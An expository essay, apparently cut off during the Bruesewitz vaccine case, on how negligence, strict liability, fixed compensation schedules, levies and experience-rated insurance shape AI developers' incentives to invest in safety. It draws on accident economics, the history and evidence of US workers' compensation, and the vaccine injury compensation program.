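# Fixed compensation schedules and fault-based liability as incentives for AI developers to invest in safety

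## How payments for harm shape spending on safety

Liability law determines who bears the cost when one party's activity injures another. In most countries the victim can sue the injurer for damages, which should equal the loss. For some kinds of harm, such as injuries at work, legislatures have replaced or supplemented the lawsuit with funds that pay set amounts. Under either system, whoever pays may have a reason to spend money on preventing accidents. Economists began to analyse this effect in the 1960s, usually using motorists, doctors and manufacturers as examples. The same analysis applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

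A developer about to deploy an AI system that could injure people if it malfunctions can take three kinds of precaution, meaning steps taken at its own expense to make harm less likely or less severe. It can buy safeguards whose value it already knows, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a human check before the system acts. It can search for undiscovered flaws by testing the system under unusual conditions. It can also repair the flaws it finds, which may mean retraining the system or withdrawing a product that earns money. To motivate a developer to buy a known safeguard, the threat of having to pay for harm only has to be large enough to justify the safeguard's price. A search is harder to motivate, because knowing about a flaw is worth money to the developer only if the developer would then act differently.

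### The legal rules and four design choices

Under negligence, or fault-based liability, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the loss (P) times its size (L). Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, normally at the full assessed loss. No-fault compensation goes to victims whether or not anyone was careless, and the money may come from the injurer or from a pooled fund. No-fault schemes often use a schedule, which fixes in advance the payment for each kind of injury or death without assessing the individual victim's loss.

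These labels overlap, and it is more useful to describe a scheme by four design choices.

- What triggers payment. It may be proof of carelessness, proof that the injurer caused the harm, or simply an injury of a listed kind.
- How much the victim receives. The sum may be the loss as a court assesses it, or a figure from a schedule.
- Who pays. The bill may go to the injurer, to its insurer, to taxpayers or to a whole industry. Many funds collect a flat levy, a contribution that does not change with the payer's own safety record.
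- Whether victims may still sue. Exclusivity is a rule that victims who can claim from a scheme may not also go to court. Without it, the threat of a lawsuit goes on affecting the developer however the scheme raises its own money.

A compensation schedule sets only the amount paid for a harm. A legislature could use one with negligence liability as easily as with a no-fault fund, and it could charge the injurer or spread the cost across everyone. Much of the worry that fixed payments make firms careless is about who pays.

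### The accident model

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the standard treatment. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, starts from an injurer that chooses how much to spend on care. Write x for that spending, p(x) for the chance that a deployment causes harm, H for the size of the harm in money and D for what the developer has to pay if the harm occurs. The chance p(x) falls as x rises. The developer picks the x that minimises its own expected cost,

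x + p(x)D,

while society does best at the x that minimises

x + p(x)H.

The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, so some accidents remain even at the best level of care. The simplest model assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10% chance of losing $100m the same as a certain loss of $10m. It also assumes that victims can do nothing to protect themselves, that all of them claim compensation, and that the developer can always pay.

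A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. A developer can spend nothing, $2m or $5m on care, which leaves a 10%, 4% or 3% chance, respectively, of causing $100m in harm. The table gives the expected cost of each choice to society, and to the developer under five arrangements.

| Care | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Strict liability | Negligence | $50m schedule | $30m schedule | Flat levy of $4m |
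|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m | $5m | $3m | $4m |
| $2m | 4% | $6m | $6m | $2m | $4m | $3.2m | $6m |
| $5m | 3% | $8m | $8m | $5m | $6.5m | $5.9m | $9m |

Spending $2m is best for society because it removes $6m of expected harm, whereas the next $3m would remove only $1m more. Under strict liability D equals H, so the developer's costs equal society's and it also chooses $2m. Suppose that under negligence the court sets due care at $2m. A developer that spends this much owes nothing when harm occurs, so its total cost is $2m. Spending less would expose it to $10m of expected liability, and spending more would bring it no benefit. Negligence and strict liability therefore lead to the same level of care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) traces this result to a proof by Brown in 1973.

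In the schedule columns, the developer itself pays the listed sum, D, after any accident, careless or not. Care costs $2m and cuts the chance of paying by six percentage points, so it is worth buying only if 6% of D exceeds $2m, which means D must be above $33.3m. A $50m schedule is therefore high enough, although it covers only half the loss, but a $30m schedule is too low. The developer would overspend if D exceeded $300m, because the last $3m of care lowers the chance of harm by only one point. The safe range is this wide because the developer can choose from only three levels of care. Shavell shows that when care can vary smoothly, any payment below the harm produces too little care under strict liability.

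A flat levy of any size gives the developer no incentive to spend on safety. It adds the same $4m to every row, so spending nothing is still cheapest, and raising the levy to $40m would not change the ranking.

Negligence can induce due care with lower payments than strict liability requires, because a careful developer escapes all liability, not just part of it. In the example, the developer takes due care if 10% of D exceeds $2m, so any payment above $20m is enough. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, credits this point to Cooter and adds that it depends on a jump in liability at the line between careful and careless. The jump can disappear if courts make a careless injurer pay only for accidents that care would have prevented. Of every ten accidents that the careless developer causes here, four would have happened anyway. If the court excuses those four, the threshold goes back up to $33.3m.

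### How much of the activity takes place

The total harm depends on both how much care a company takes and its activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity it does. For an AI developer, the activity level might be how many systems it deploys, or in how many settings.

Suppose the developer has four possible deployments, worth $20m, $9m, $5m and $1m to it before any safety costs. When the developer takes the right care, each deployment costs society $6m, made up of $2m for the care and an average of $4m for the harm that still occurs 4% of the time. Only the $20m and $9m deployments are therefore worthwhile. Under strict liability the developer bears the full $6m and goes ahead with only those two. Under negligence it pays for the care but not the harm, so it also goes ahead with the $5m deployment, at a net loss to society of $1m. Under a flat annual levy it goes ahead with all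 four and takes no care in any of them.

Courts could in principle treat an excessive amount of activity as negligent. Shavell suggests that they rarely do so because they would have to work out both how much activity took place and how much would have been right. The omission matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when done properly, such as blasting. For an AI system that due care makes nearly harmless, the gap between the rules would be small. A levy can discourage excessive activity if the fund charges it for each deployment instead of each year. If the levy were $10m per deployment, which is the expected harm from a careless one, the developer in the example would make only the $20m deployment, but it would still take no care over it.

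### What a court can and cannot see

For negligence and strict liability to perform equally well, the court must know the right level of care and be able to observe the actual level. Strict liability requires the court to measure only the harm, while negligence also requires it to know what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped.

Courts' mistakes can lead firms to take too much care or too little. When courts misjudge visible precautions at random, firms tend to take too much. Shavell gives an example in which moderate care, at a cost of 3, is best for society, and high care costs 5. If courts misread the level of care by one step a third of the time, and by two steps 5% of the time, the injurer chooses high care, because the extra 2 is less than the expected cost of the mistaken verdicts it prevents. Doctors do the same when they order a redundant test that leaves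 a clear record.

Negligence law gives little incentive to take precautions that courts cannot observe. A court cannot tell how often a driver checks the mirror, so the driver gains no legal benefit from checking more often. Under strict liability the driver would still benefit, because each check lowers the chance of having to pay. Safety research is largely this kind of precaution. To find a firm negligent for not investigating, a court has to work out how likely the investigation was to succeed at the time, what success would have been worth and what the work would have cost. Shavell gives the example of a drug company that could look for a substitute for a known drug that lacks its side effect. The company may decide not to look if it believes that no court will ever learn of the opportunity, and starting the work could itself create evidence that the opportunity existed. Similarly, an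 AI company that writes down a suspicion about its own system could create evidence that it had an opportunity to investigate.

These arguments for strict liability assume that only the injurer can prevent the accident. If victims always receive full compensation, they have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can restore some of that incentive by refusing damages to careless victims, but this does not limit how often victims expose themselves to the risk. Liability rules of any kind are also less necessary when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because these customers put pressure on the seller by paying less for a dangerous product, which bystanders cannot do.

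### The case for fixed sums

The best-known argument for scheduling damages appeared in a 1989 article by Randall Bovbjerg of the Urban Institute and two Vanderbilt University professors, the economist Frank Sloan and the legal scholar James Blumstein. They wrote about damages for pain and suffering, which make up about half of the total award in some areas of American injury law. Avraham (2006) explains in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* that judges tell jurors to rely only on their "collective enlightened conscience" and do not let them hear what other juries gave for similar injuries. Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein grouped jury awards from Florida and Kansas City by severity of injury and focused on how unpredictable the awards were. Their work and later research agree that awards are not simply random, but litigants still face real uncertainty. Avraham mentions a hospital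 that settled with an injured child for $500,000 while the jury was deliberating, then learned that the jury had been about to reject the claim.

The problem also exists outside the United States. Visscher and Karapanou (2015), in *Non-pecuniary losses in the economic analysis of torts*, report that awards for non-pecuniary losses vary considerably between countries and even within them, and that courts in some countries already use tables and tariffs. They propose setting the figures in advance using quality-adjusted life years, a health economics measure that combines the severity and duration of an impairment. They also insist that damages must reflect the whole loss if injurers are to take enough care, so they are arguing for consistent payments, not low ones. Avraham is wary of treating consistency as the goal, because abolishing liability would also treat all victims alike, since none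 would be paid anything.

Administrative cost also matters. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Part of that money goes to arguing over the amount of harm. The victim and the injurer will each spend up to a dollar to shift the assessed harm by a dollar in their favor, whether or not the result affects anyone's future conduct. A fixed schedule avoids this expense by setting the amount in advance.

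### Average payments and the reason to find out

Replacing individual assessment with a fixed schedule weakens incentives for safety only if injurers know, or could learn, how much harm they are likely to cause before they choose their precautions. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that accurate damages lead injurers to match their precautions to the likely harm and prompt uninformed injurers to learn about the risks before they act. To the extent that injurers do not know the possible harm when they choose their precautions, accuracy cannot affect what they do and has no social value. A driver cannot know whether the pedestrian ahead is a surgeon or a pensioner, and would drive much the same if courts took their awards from a table of averages. But if an injurer could have learned more about the likely harm, an average payment removes its reason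 to do so.

We can use the AI example to calculate how much that reason matters in dollars. Suppose the $100m was an average across deployments. One deployment in ten is dangerous and would cause $640m of harm if it went wrong, while the other nine would cause $40m each. Care costs the same as before and has the same effect on the chance of an accident. The total costs to society are then as follows.

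| Kind of deployment | Harm | No care | $2m of care | $5m of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (10%) | $640m | $64m | $27.6m | $24.2m |
| Ordinary (90%) | $40m | $4m | $3.6m | $6.2m |

A developer that cannot tell dangerous deployments from the rest does best to spend $2m on every deployment, at an average total cost of $6m. One that can tell them apart spends $5m on each dangerous deployment and $2m on each of the others, which lowers its average total cost to $5.66m (10% of $24.2m plus 90% of $3.6m). Telling them apart therefore saves $0.34m per deployment. Under strict liability with accurate damages, the developer keeps that saving, so it will pay for any test that identifies the dangerous deployments and costs less than $0.34m per deployment.

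If a flat payment of $100m per accident replaces accurate damages, the payment is still right on average and the developer still spends $2m on care. But it would spend the same $2m on the dangerous deployments even if it knew which ones they were. Another $3m of care there would prevent $6.4m of expected harm but save the developer only $1m in expected payments. Because the test would not change its spending, the developer will not pay for it.

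Negligence may do better or worse than the flat payment, depending on how courts treat a developer's ignorance. If courts judge the developer by what it actually knew, one that never tests meets the standard by spending $2m per deployment. One that tests must spend $5m on each deployment it now knows to be dangerous, so its average rises to $2.3m before the cost of the test, and testing leaves it worse off. If courts instead require $5m on every dangerous deployment, whatever the developer knew, the untested developer faces an average cost of $4.56m (its $2m of care plus liability for accidents in the dangerous tenth). A test that lowers this to $2.3m is worth $2.26m to the developer. That is more than six times the test's value to society, so the developer might pay for testing that costs more than it saves. An ideal court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the test,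 but Shavell expects courts to handle that question badly.

Assuming a flat $100m payment per accident understates the incentive that most real schedules give developers to find out which deployments are dangerous, because those schedules set a payment for each injury or death. If the dangerous deployments would injure sixteen times as many people, the total payment would also be sixteen times as large, and developers would still have a reason to identify them. They lose that reason when the difference in harm comes from something the schedule leaves out, such as how much each victim loses within a single category of injury, or uncovered damage to property and public services.

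Shavell, citing work by Spier from 1994, notes that accurate damages also matter if an injurer can't predict the harm but can take precautions that reduce its severity. For example, a containment measure such as an emergency shutdown might cost $1m and leave the chance of an accident at 4%, but halve the harm from $100m to $50m. This reduces expected harm to society by $2m. A developer that pays for the actual loss will install the shutdown, but one that pays a flat sum per accident will not, because its payment doesn't fall with the harm.

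### Injurers that cannot pay

Every result so far assumed that the developer can pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who cannot, and observed that both firms and individuals can face judgments larger than their assets and insurance combined. An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes, so it has no reason to fear the part it cannot pay. In the model, the injurer's assets replace D whenever they are smaller than the damages.

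If the harm is $100m, a strictly liable developer with less than $33.3m in assets takes no care, ignoring that money spent on care also reduces what a court could seize. The arithmetic is the same as for a schedule that is too low. Under negligence the threshold is $20m, so a start-up with $25m would take care under negligence but not under strict liability. The same jump in liability at the line of due care causes this reversal of the usual ranking.

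The effect on the search for severe risks begins at much higher levels of wealth. In the extended example, spending $5m on a dangerous deployment pays off only if the developer stands to lose more than $300m. A developer with $100m in assets would spend $2m on every deployment, dangerous or not, so the test is worthless to it even if damages are perfectly accurate. Shavell illustrates the general point with a nuclear power plant owner considering an extra concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell matters only in an accident that would cost far more than the owner's net worth, so liability gives the owner little reason to build it. Firms can reduce what they stand to lose even further by moving assets into a holding company.

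When an injurer has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause, legislatures can make a wealthier party liable, such as a parent company or a contractor, provided that party has some control over the injurer. They can bar firms below a minimum level of assets from the activity, at the risk of excluding some that would do more good than harm. Direct safety regulation and criminal penalties do not depend on the injurer's wealth in the same way, although regulators need to know which precautions are worth requiring. Legislatures can also impose a tax equal to the expected harm. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1m of damage. The firm could not pay for all of the damage but can easily pay a $10,000 tax, and if the tax falls when the risk falls, the firm has a reason to reduce the risk.

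### Insurance and experience rating

An insurance premium can work like such a tax if the insurer can see how much care the developer takes. In the original example, the insurer would charge $10m to cover a careless deployment and $4m to cover one with $2m of care. The developer would face total costs of $10m or $6m, so it would choose to be careful even though the insurer pays every claim. Shavell shows that full coverage is compatible with the right level of care when the insurer can observe that care. If the insurer cannot observe it, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take any care, so insurers in that position leave part of the loss with the customer. Judgment-proof firms tend to buy too little cover on their own, since much of the premium would go towards damages they could never have paid anyway. Compulsory insurance improves their care if insurers can observe precautions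 and set premiums accordingly, but otherwise can reduce it further.

Insurers and public funds often use experience rating, which sets a payer's premium or levy according to the claims it has caused. This restores the incentive to take care that a flat levy removes, and it can do so without passing on the full cost of each claim. In the example, raising a developer's later premiums by a little over a third of the $100m it has cost the fund is enough to make the $2m of care worthwhile, if the developer expects to stay in business long enough to pay them.

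The method depends on claims data. An insurer might think a new developer is equally likely to be careful, with a 4% chance of an accident per deployment, or careless, with a 10% chance. After ten deployments without an accident, the probability that the developer is careful would rise only to about 66%. If both risks were a hundred times smaller, ten clean deployments would barely move the estimate from 50%. For harm that rare, a premium can reward care only if the insurer inspects the developer's precautions directly.

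## Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation pays employees for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. It combines a fixed compensation schedule with exclusivity and, for larger employers, experience rating. American states have run such schemes for more than a century, so economists have a long record of how these rules affect safety.

### The bargain of the 1910s

Before about 1910, an injured American worker had to show that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could escape liability if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if the danger was a normal part of the job, or if the worker's own carelessness had contributed. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, gathered surveys of what the families of workers killed on the job received. Families that received anything got about one year's earnings on average.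 Including families that got nothing, the average was about half a year's earnings.

Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states replaced this system, with support from workers, employers and insurers. Employers became liable for nearly all injuries arising from the job, and workers gave up the right to sue them for more. The benefits replaced at most two-thirds of lost wages, whereas a worker who won a negligence case was supposed to recover the whole loss. Employers fought for that limit, partly because they expected fully insured workers to be less careful.

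The new benefits still cost employers more than the lawsuits had. In most states, the family of a worker killed on the job now received about two to eight years' earnings. Surveys in 1915 found that only 2.9% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing. Across all injuries, payments rose by 75% to 200% as a share of payroll. The schedule paid less than the full loss, but the negligence system it replaced had in practice paid far less than the damages the law provided for. Employers recovered part of the cost by paying lower wages to non-union workers in coal and lumber.

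### The price of a hand

Most states still set compensation for permanent injuries by body part. In New York, the loss of an arm entitles a worker to 312 weeks of benefits, according to the New York State Senate's *Schedule in case of disability*. The schedule gives 288 weeks for a leg, 244 for a hand, 160 for an eye, 75 for a thumb and 15 for a little finger. Workers with partial loss of use receive a proportionate share.

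The weekly benefit is two-thirds of the worker's average weekly wage, up to a maximum. For injuries between July 2026 and June 2027, the maximum is $1,281.50, according to *NY Workers' Comp Board Sets New Min, Max Weekly Benefits* from Big I New York, an insurance agents' association. A worker earning $1,200 a week who loses a hand receives $800 a week for 244 weeks, or $195,200. A worker earning $3,000 a week who loses a hand receives the maximum, which totals $312,686. The employer's insurer pays the medical bills separately.

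The number of weeks is a political choice. The Illinois Workers' Compensation Commission's *Permanent Partial Disability Benefits Schedule of Body Parts* gives 205 weeks for a hand, while Georgia allows at most 160, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Workers Comp 2024* (2024). Compensation depends on the worker's wage but not on how the injury affects that person's life, so a pianist and a translator on the same pay receive the same sum for a lost finger. In New York, however, workers who lose at least half the use of an arm, leg, hand or foot can receive more if the injury still reduces their earning capacity when the scheduled weeks run out.

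### From claims to premiums

Employers usually buy insurance to cover these payments, so the effect on safety depends on how insurers set the premium. In most states they follow a plan from the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), a body that collects claims data. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, in its 2021 edition, explains the method. The insurer first works out a manual premium from the payroll and the type of work. In one example the rate is $63.17 per $100 of payroll for roofers and $0.75 for office staff. The insurer then multiplies the manual premium by an experience modification, M, which compares the employer's claims with those of similar employers:

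M = (Ap + wAe + (1 − w)Ee + B) / (E + B)

Here Ap is the cost of the employer's claims over about three years, counting only the first $18,000 of each claim. Ae is the cost above $18,000 per claim. E is the total cost expected of an average employer of that type and size, and Ee is the part of E expected to come from costs above $18,000 per claim. The weight w is small for small employers and rises with size. B is a stabilising amount that keeps M from moving too far from 1.

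NCCI's example employer has an E of $176,190, an Ee of $120,018, a w of 0.14 and a B of $47,400. The table uses these values for four hypothetical employers, each with a manual premium of $80,000 a year. It also counts at most $250,000 of any single claim in the formula, a limit NCCI gives as an illustration.

| Claims over three years | Total cost of claims | Modification | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|---|
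| None | $0 | 0.67 | $53,600 |
| Ten of $20,000 | $200,000 | 1.49 | $119,200 |
| One of $200,000 | $200,000 | 0.87 | $69,600 |
| One of $5m | $5m | 0.90 | $72,000 |

The employer with ten injuries pays $65,600 more a year than the employer with none. A claim normally affects the premium for three years, so the ten injuries cost the employer about $197,000 in extra premiums, nearly as much as the workers received. The premium therefore works almost like strict liability for frequent injuries of moderate cost.

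The incentive to prevent harm is much weaker when the harm is rare and severe. The employer with one $5m injury still pays lower premiums than the average employer, and the injury adds only about $55,000 to its premiums over three years. Suppose a $10,000 repair would remove a 1% chance of that injury. The repair would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the employer only about $550 in expected premiums.

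NCCI discounts large claims because the cost of an accident depends heavily on chance. A death costs far more if the worker leaves a young family, for instance, and one huge claim is a poor guide to next year's claims. The same reasoning appears in Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-17-855*. Pennsylvania's plan, in PCRB's *Section VI Rating Procedure*, also leaves out the part of an accident's cost above a set point. Limiting the weight of large claims makes sense for forecasting, but an employer deciding whether to prevent a disaster needs to face its full expected cost.

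Small firms face even weaker incentives. In a 2008 research review for Workers' Compensation Policy Review, John Ruser, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, notes that the vast majority of American employers pay the manual premium, which is not adjusted for their own claims, although they employ only a small fraction of covered workers. For them the premium is close to a flat levy on payroll. Some large firms, by contrast, insure themselves and pay every claim directly.

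### Accident deaths when the states switched

States switched to workers' compensation in different years, so economists can check whether accident deaths changed after the switch. James Chelius used death records from 26 states for 1900 to 1940. He counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened in workplaces, and divided them by each state's labour force. After allowing for safety regulations, he found that workers' compensation reduced the death rate, as did the earlier employers' liability laws, which had weakened employers' defences in negligence cases. Fishback and Kantor report that Buffum's re-analysis reproduced the fall using Chelius's method, but that other methods showed a smaller fall that could have been due to chance.

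Fishback found the opposite in coal mining. He compared death rates in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, working days and strikes. Death rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation and 20% higher under employers' liability laws. In Buffum's separate sample, the increases were 19% and 25%.

The likely reason for the disagreement is that miners controlled much of the danger themselves. They worked in separate rooms underground and were paid by the ton, so they lost earnings when they stopped loading coal to prop up the roof. Under negligence law, a miner hurt by a roof fall he could have prevented would probably have received little or nothing. Workers' compensation covered him anyway, so he had less to lose by working faster and taking more risks. A foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty miners, and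 mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors. In a factory, a foreman could see sixty workers in about two hours, and blade guards protected even careless operators.

Fishback and Kantor offer this explanation as speculation, and they cannot rule out that states recorded mining deaths more fully after the switch. If they are right, the coal result is most relevant to AI when the people entitled to compensation also control the danger. A business that can claim for damage caused by an AI system it leaves unsupervised might behave like the miners. Bystanders have much less opportunity to do so.

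Viscusi and Moore studied the modern system in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), using a 1982 household survey and federal records of deaths at work. They estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. They extrapolated this figure from the relationship between benefits and death rates, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison with places that had no scheme would be. They also found that higher benefits led to lower wages, so premiums overstate what the system costs employers.

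Workers' compensation can weaken safety through its effect on wages when employers' premiums barely depend on their claims. *Workers' Compensation, Wages, and the Risk of Injury* (Ehrenberg, 1985) considers a labour market in which dangerous employers have to pay higher wages. Workers who can count on benefits if they are injured accept less extra pay for the danger. An employer whose premiums fully reflect its claims pays for those benefits, which cancels out the saving on wages and leaves its incentives unchanged. If premiums barely depend on claims, the employer keeps most of the saving while other firms share the cost of the benefits, so it has less reason to prevent injuries than before. If wages did not fully reflect the danger in the first place, premiums that fully reflect claims improve safety. A fund for AI harm with flat contributions could similarly weaken developers' incentives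 if customers who expected compensation stopped demanding a lower price for a riskier product.

### Benefits, firm size and reported injuries

Reported injuries usually rise when workers' compensation benefits do, which is a common objection to the idea that workers' compensation improves safety. In data from 35 states in the 1970s, Butler and Worrall found that a 10% increase in benefits went with a 4% increase in claims. Workers might be taking less care or be more willing to report injuries.

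Ruser's review gives two reasons to think that reporting explains part of the rise. Moore and Viscusi, and Ruser in his own work, found that deaths, which are hard to invent or hide, generally fell as benefits rose. Some studies also found that higher benefits increased hard-to-diagnose injuries such as back sprains more than cuts and fractures, although a study of claims in six states found the reverse.

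Ruser's *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* also used differences in firm size to test whether experience rating matters, with data on 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. Higher benefits give workers in every firm the same reason to be less careful or to report more injuries, but only a rated employer's premium rises with its own claims. If rating works, higher benefits should therefore increase injuries less in large firms, whose premiums depend more on their own claims. The prediction held for injuries as a whole, but the evidence was weaker for injuries that kept people off work.

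His 1991 study of individual workplaces found a clearer difference between small and large ones. A 10% rise in benefits increased injury rates by 3.8% to 7.7% in workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, and by at most 1.8% in those with more than 500. Large firms can spread the cost of safety staff over more workers, so they would probably have fewer injuries even without experience rating, but this does not obviously explain why their injury rates respond less to benefits. Chelius and Smith, however, found no effect of experience rating in two studies. They suggested that this was because the premium changes were small, arrived years later and came from a formula that many employers may not understand.

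Even where experience rating reduces claims, it may not reduce injuries. An employer can lower its premium by making work safer, but also by disputing claims or pressing injured people to return early. Thomason and Pozzebon surveyed 450 firms in Quebec and found that experience rating encouraged both safety measures and aggressive claims management. Most states using the NCCI plan count only 30% of the cost of a claim that involves medical costs but no lost wages, which gives employers less reason to pay small bills themselves to keep the injury off the record.

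An AI developer whose levy depended on reported incidents would face the same choice as an employer between preventing incidents and hiding them. Hiding them might be easier for the developer, because a worker knows about a broken arm, but someone harmed by a faulty automated decision may never learn of the fault.

### Experience rating in British Columbia and California

In 1986 British Columbia began to extend experience rating to almost all employers, so researchers can compare the same firms before and after the change. Until then the province had used it only in a few industries, such as logging and construction. The new plan could raise or lower a firm's basic rate by up to a third, so a firm with a basic rate of $3 per $100 of payroll might pay from $2 to $4.

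Researchers followed 4,293 newly rated firms from 1983 to 1992. Total claims fell by about 8% when they analysed the data by industry, and by 21% when they analysed it by firm. They put more weight on the 8% figure because they had wage data only for whole industries. Claims for short-term disability fell by a similar amount, but claims for long-term disability rose by a third. Deaths showed no clear change, but were too rare for a reliable estimate.

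The rise in long-term claims may be due to how the plan counted costs. It included only what the board paid within a review period of about two and a half years, and the board often assessed permanent disabilities after that. An employer could therefore lower its premium by reducing or hiding minor claims, or by delaying a pension decision until the cost no longer counted. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall in minor claims came from safer work. Nearly all firms joined the plan within a short period, leaving few unrated firms for comparison.

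Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used comparison groups in a more recent study of California claims from 2008 to 2019, *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* They did the study for the insurance bureau that publishes the state's modifications. They first compared 5,309 employers that had just become large enough for rating with 2,644 that remained just below the threshold. Claims fell 17% more among the newly rated employers in the first year, but most firms of this size had no claims and the difference was not statistically significant.

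The second comparison used far more data, covering 14,757 employers whose modification had risen from below 100% to above it and about 226,000 rated employers with no such increase. Claims fell 3% more in the first group in the year of the increase and 8% more by the third year, and both differences were statistically significant. For injuries that kept people off work, the difference reached 11% by the third year.

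A firm's claims tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if it does nothing. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues measured changes from a later year, whose claims did not affect the new modification. But firms whose modification had risen still claimed more often than similar firms that year, so part of the later fall could have been a continuing return to normal. The extra fall also varied by size, averaging 8% over three years for medium-sized employers, 5% for large ones and only 2% for small ones.

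The study did not examine claim suppression in detail. The larger fall in lost-time injuries is some evidence against it, because such injuries are harder to hide. Construction firms responded most, with an extra fall of 15% by the third year. Some construction contracts are open only to bidders with a modification below a set level, so a high modification could lose these firms business as well as raise their insurance costs.

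### Slow diseases and asbestos

Experience rating depends on harm that appears soon and has an identifiable cause. Asbestos disease meets neither condition. Asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a cancer that usually begins in the lining around the lungs) typically appear decades after a worker first inhales the fibres. An employer that exposed its workers in 1950 might have faced no claims until the 1980s. By then it could have closed, or every manager involved in the decision could have been replaced. Even a company that expected to survive had little financial reason to act early, because at 5% interest, $100,000 of extra premiums due in thirty years is worth only about $23,000 today.

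Many of these costs never reached the employer. Early compensation laws mainly covered accidents, and some states that later added diseases set filing deadlines that could expire before symptoms appeared. A sick worker might have had several employers, and a smoker with lung cancer could struggle to show that asbestos was the cause. Wages did not make up for these costs either. According to FindLaw, analysts generally accept that workers are unlikely to receive extra pay for most health risks, and workers who did not know about the danger could not ask for it.

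Exclusivity generally prevented these workers from suing their employers, but it did not protect the companies that made the asbestos products. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an award to Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, against manufacturers that had failed to warn of the danger. Thousands of similar claims followed, and Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The threat of full damages therefore came from outside the compensation system, after much of the exposure had happened.

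Claims-based rating could miss a hidden flaw in an AI system in the same way, because a developer that had repaired the flaw and one that had never looked for it could both have no past claims.

Insurers can inspect precautions instead of waiting for claims, as some did in the early coal mines. Fishback and Kantor describe how mine owners earned lower premiums by setting up first-aid teams and training workers. Deaths still rose, because these visible measures did too little to prevent roof falls.

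## The US vaccine injury table

Workers' compensation left asbestos manufacturers open to lawsuits, but Congress gave manufacturers of routine vaccines much of the protection that employers have. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a no-fault fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, and limited the suits that injured people could bring. The program's record offers some evidence on whether companies keep looking for rare dangers in a product when someone else pays for the injuries.

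### The shortage behind the 1986 Act

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many American parents came to believe that DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), had disabled their children. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Its production problems in 1984 led to a national shortage. Families were also unhappy, because even legitimate claims were difficult and expensive to pursue.

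A vaccine is worth far more to the public than to its manufacturer, so strict liability can lead the manufacturer to stop selling it even when it does much more good than harm. Whooping cough killed about 4,000 Americans a year before routine vaccination and about 12 a year afterwards. Each vaccinated child also protects other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing.

### One claim, from petition to lawsuit

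Hannah Bruesewitz received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine as an infant in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. Her doctors eventually diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents could not go straight to an ordinary court, because anyone seeking more than $1,000 for a vaccine injury must first petition the US Court of Federal Claims. The petition names the Secretary of Health and Human Services, rather than the manufacturer, as the opposing party, and a court official called a special master decides it.

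The special master starts from the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists vaccines, injuries and the period after vaccination in which each injury must first appear. The 2017 revision includes these entries.

| Vaccine | Injury | First symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | Brain inflammation or damage | Within 72 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Brain inflammation or damage | 5 to 15 days |
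| Rotavirus | Intussusception (a folding of the bowel that blocks it) | 1 to 21 days |
| Seasonal influenza | Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) | 3 to 42 days |
| Seasonal influenza, if injected | Shoulder injury | Within 48 hours |

If a claimant's injury is in the table and began within the listed period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government must then pay unless it shows that something else caused the injury. A claimant whose injury is unlisted, or began outside that period, must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. Since the 2005 appeals court decision in *Althen*, this has required a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between the dose and the injury. Neither claimant has to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The table deals only with causation and doesn't set the amount paid, unlike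 a workers' compensation schedule that lists the number of weeks of benefits for a lost hand.

The Bruesewitzes filed in April 1995, a month after the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed Hannah's diagnosis, residual seizure disorder, from the table. The special master rejected the claim more than seven years later, in December 2002. The Act requires such decisions within 240 days, with some exceptions.

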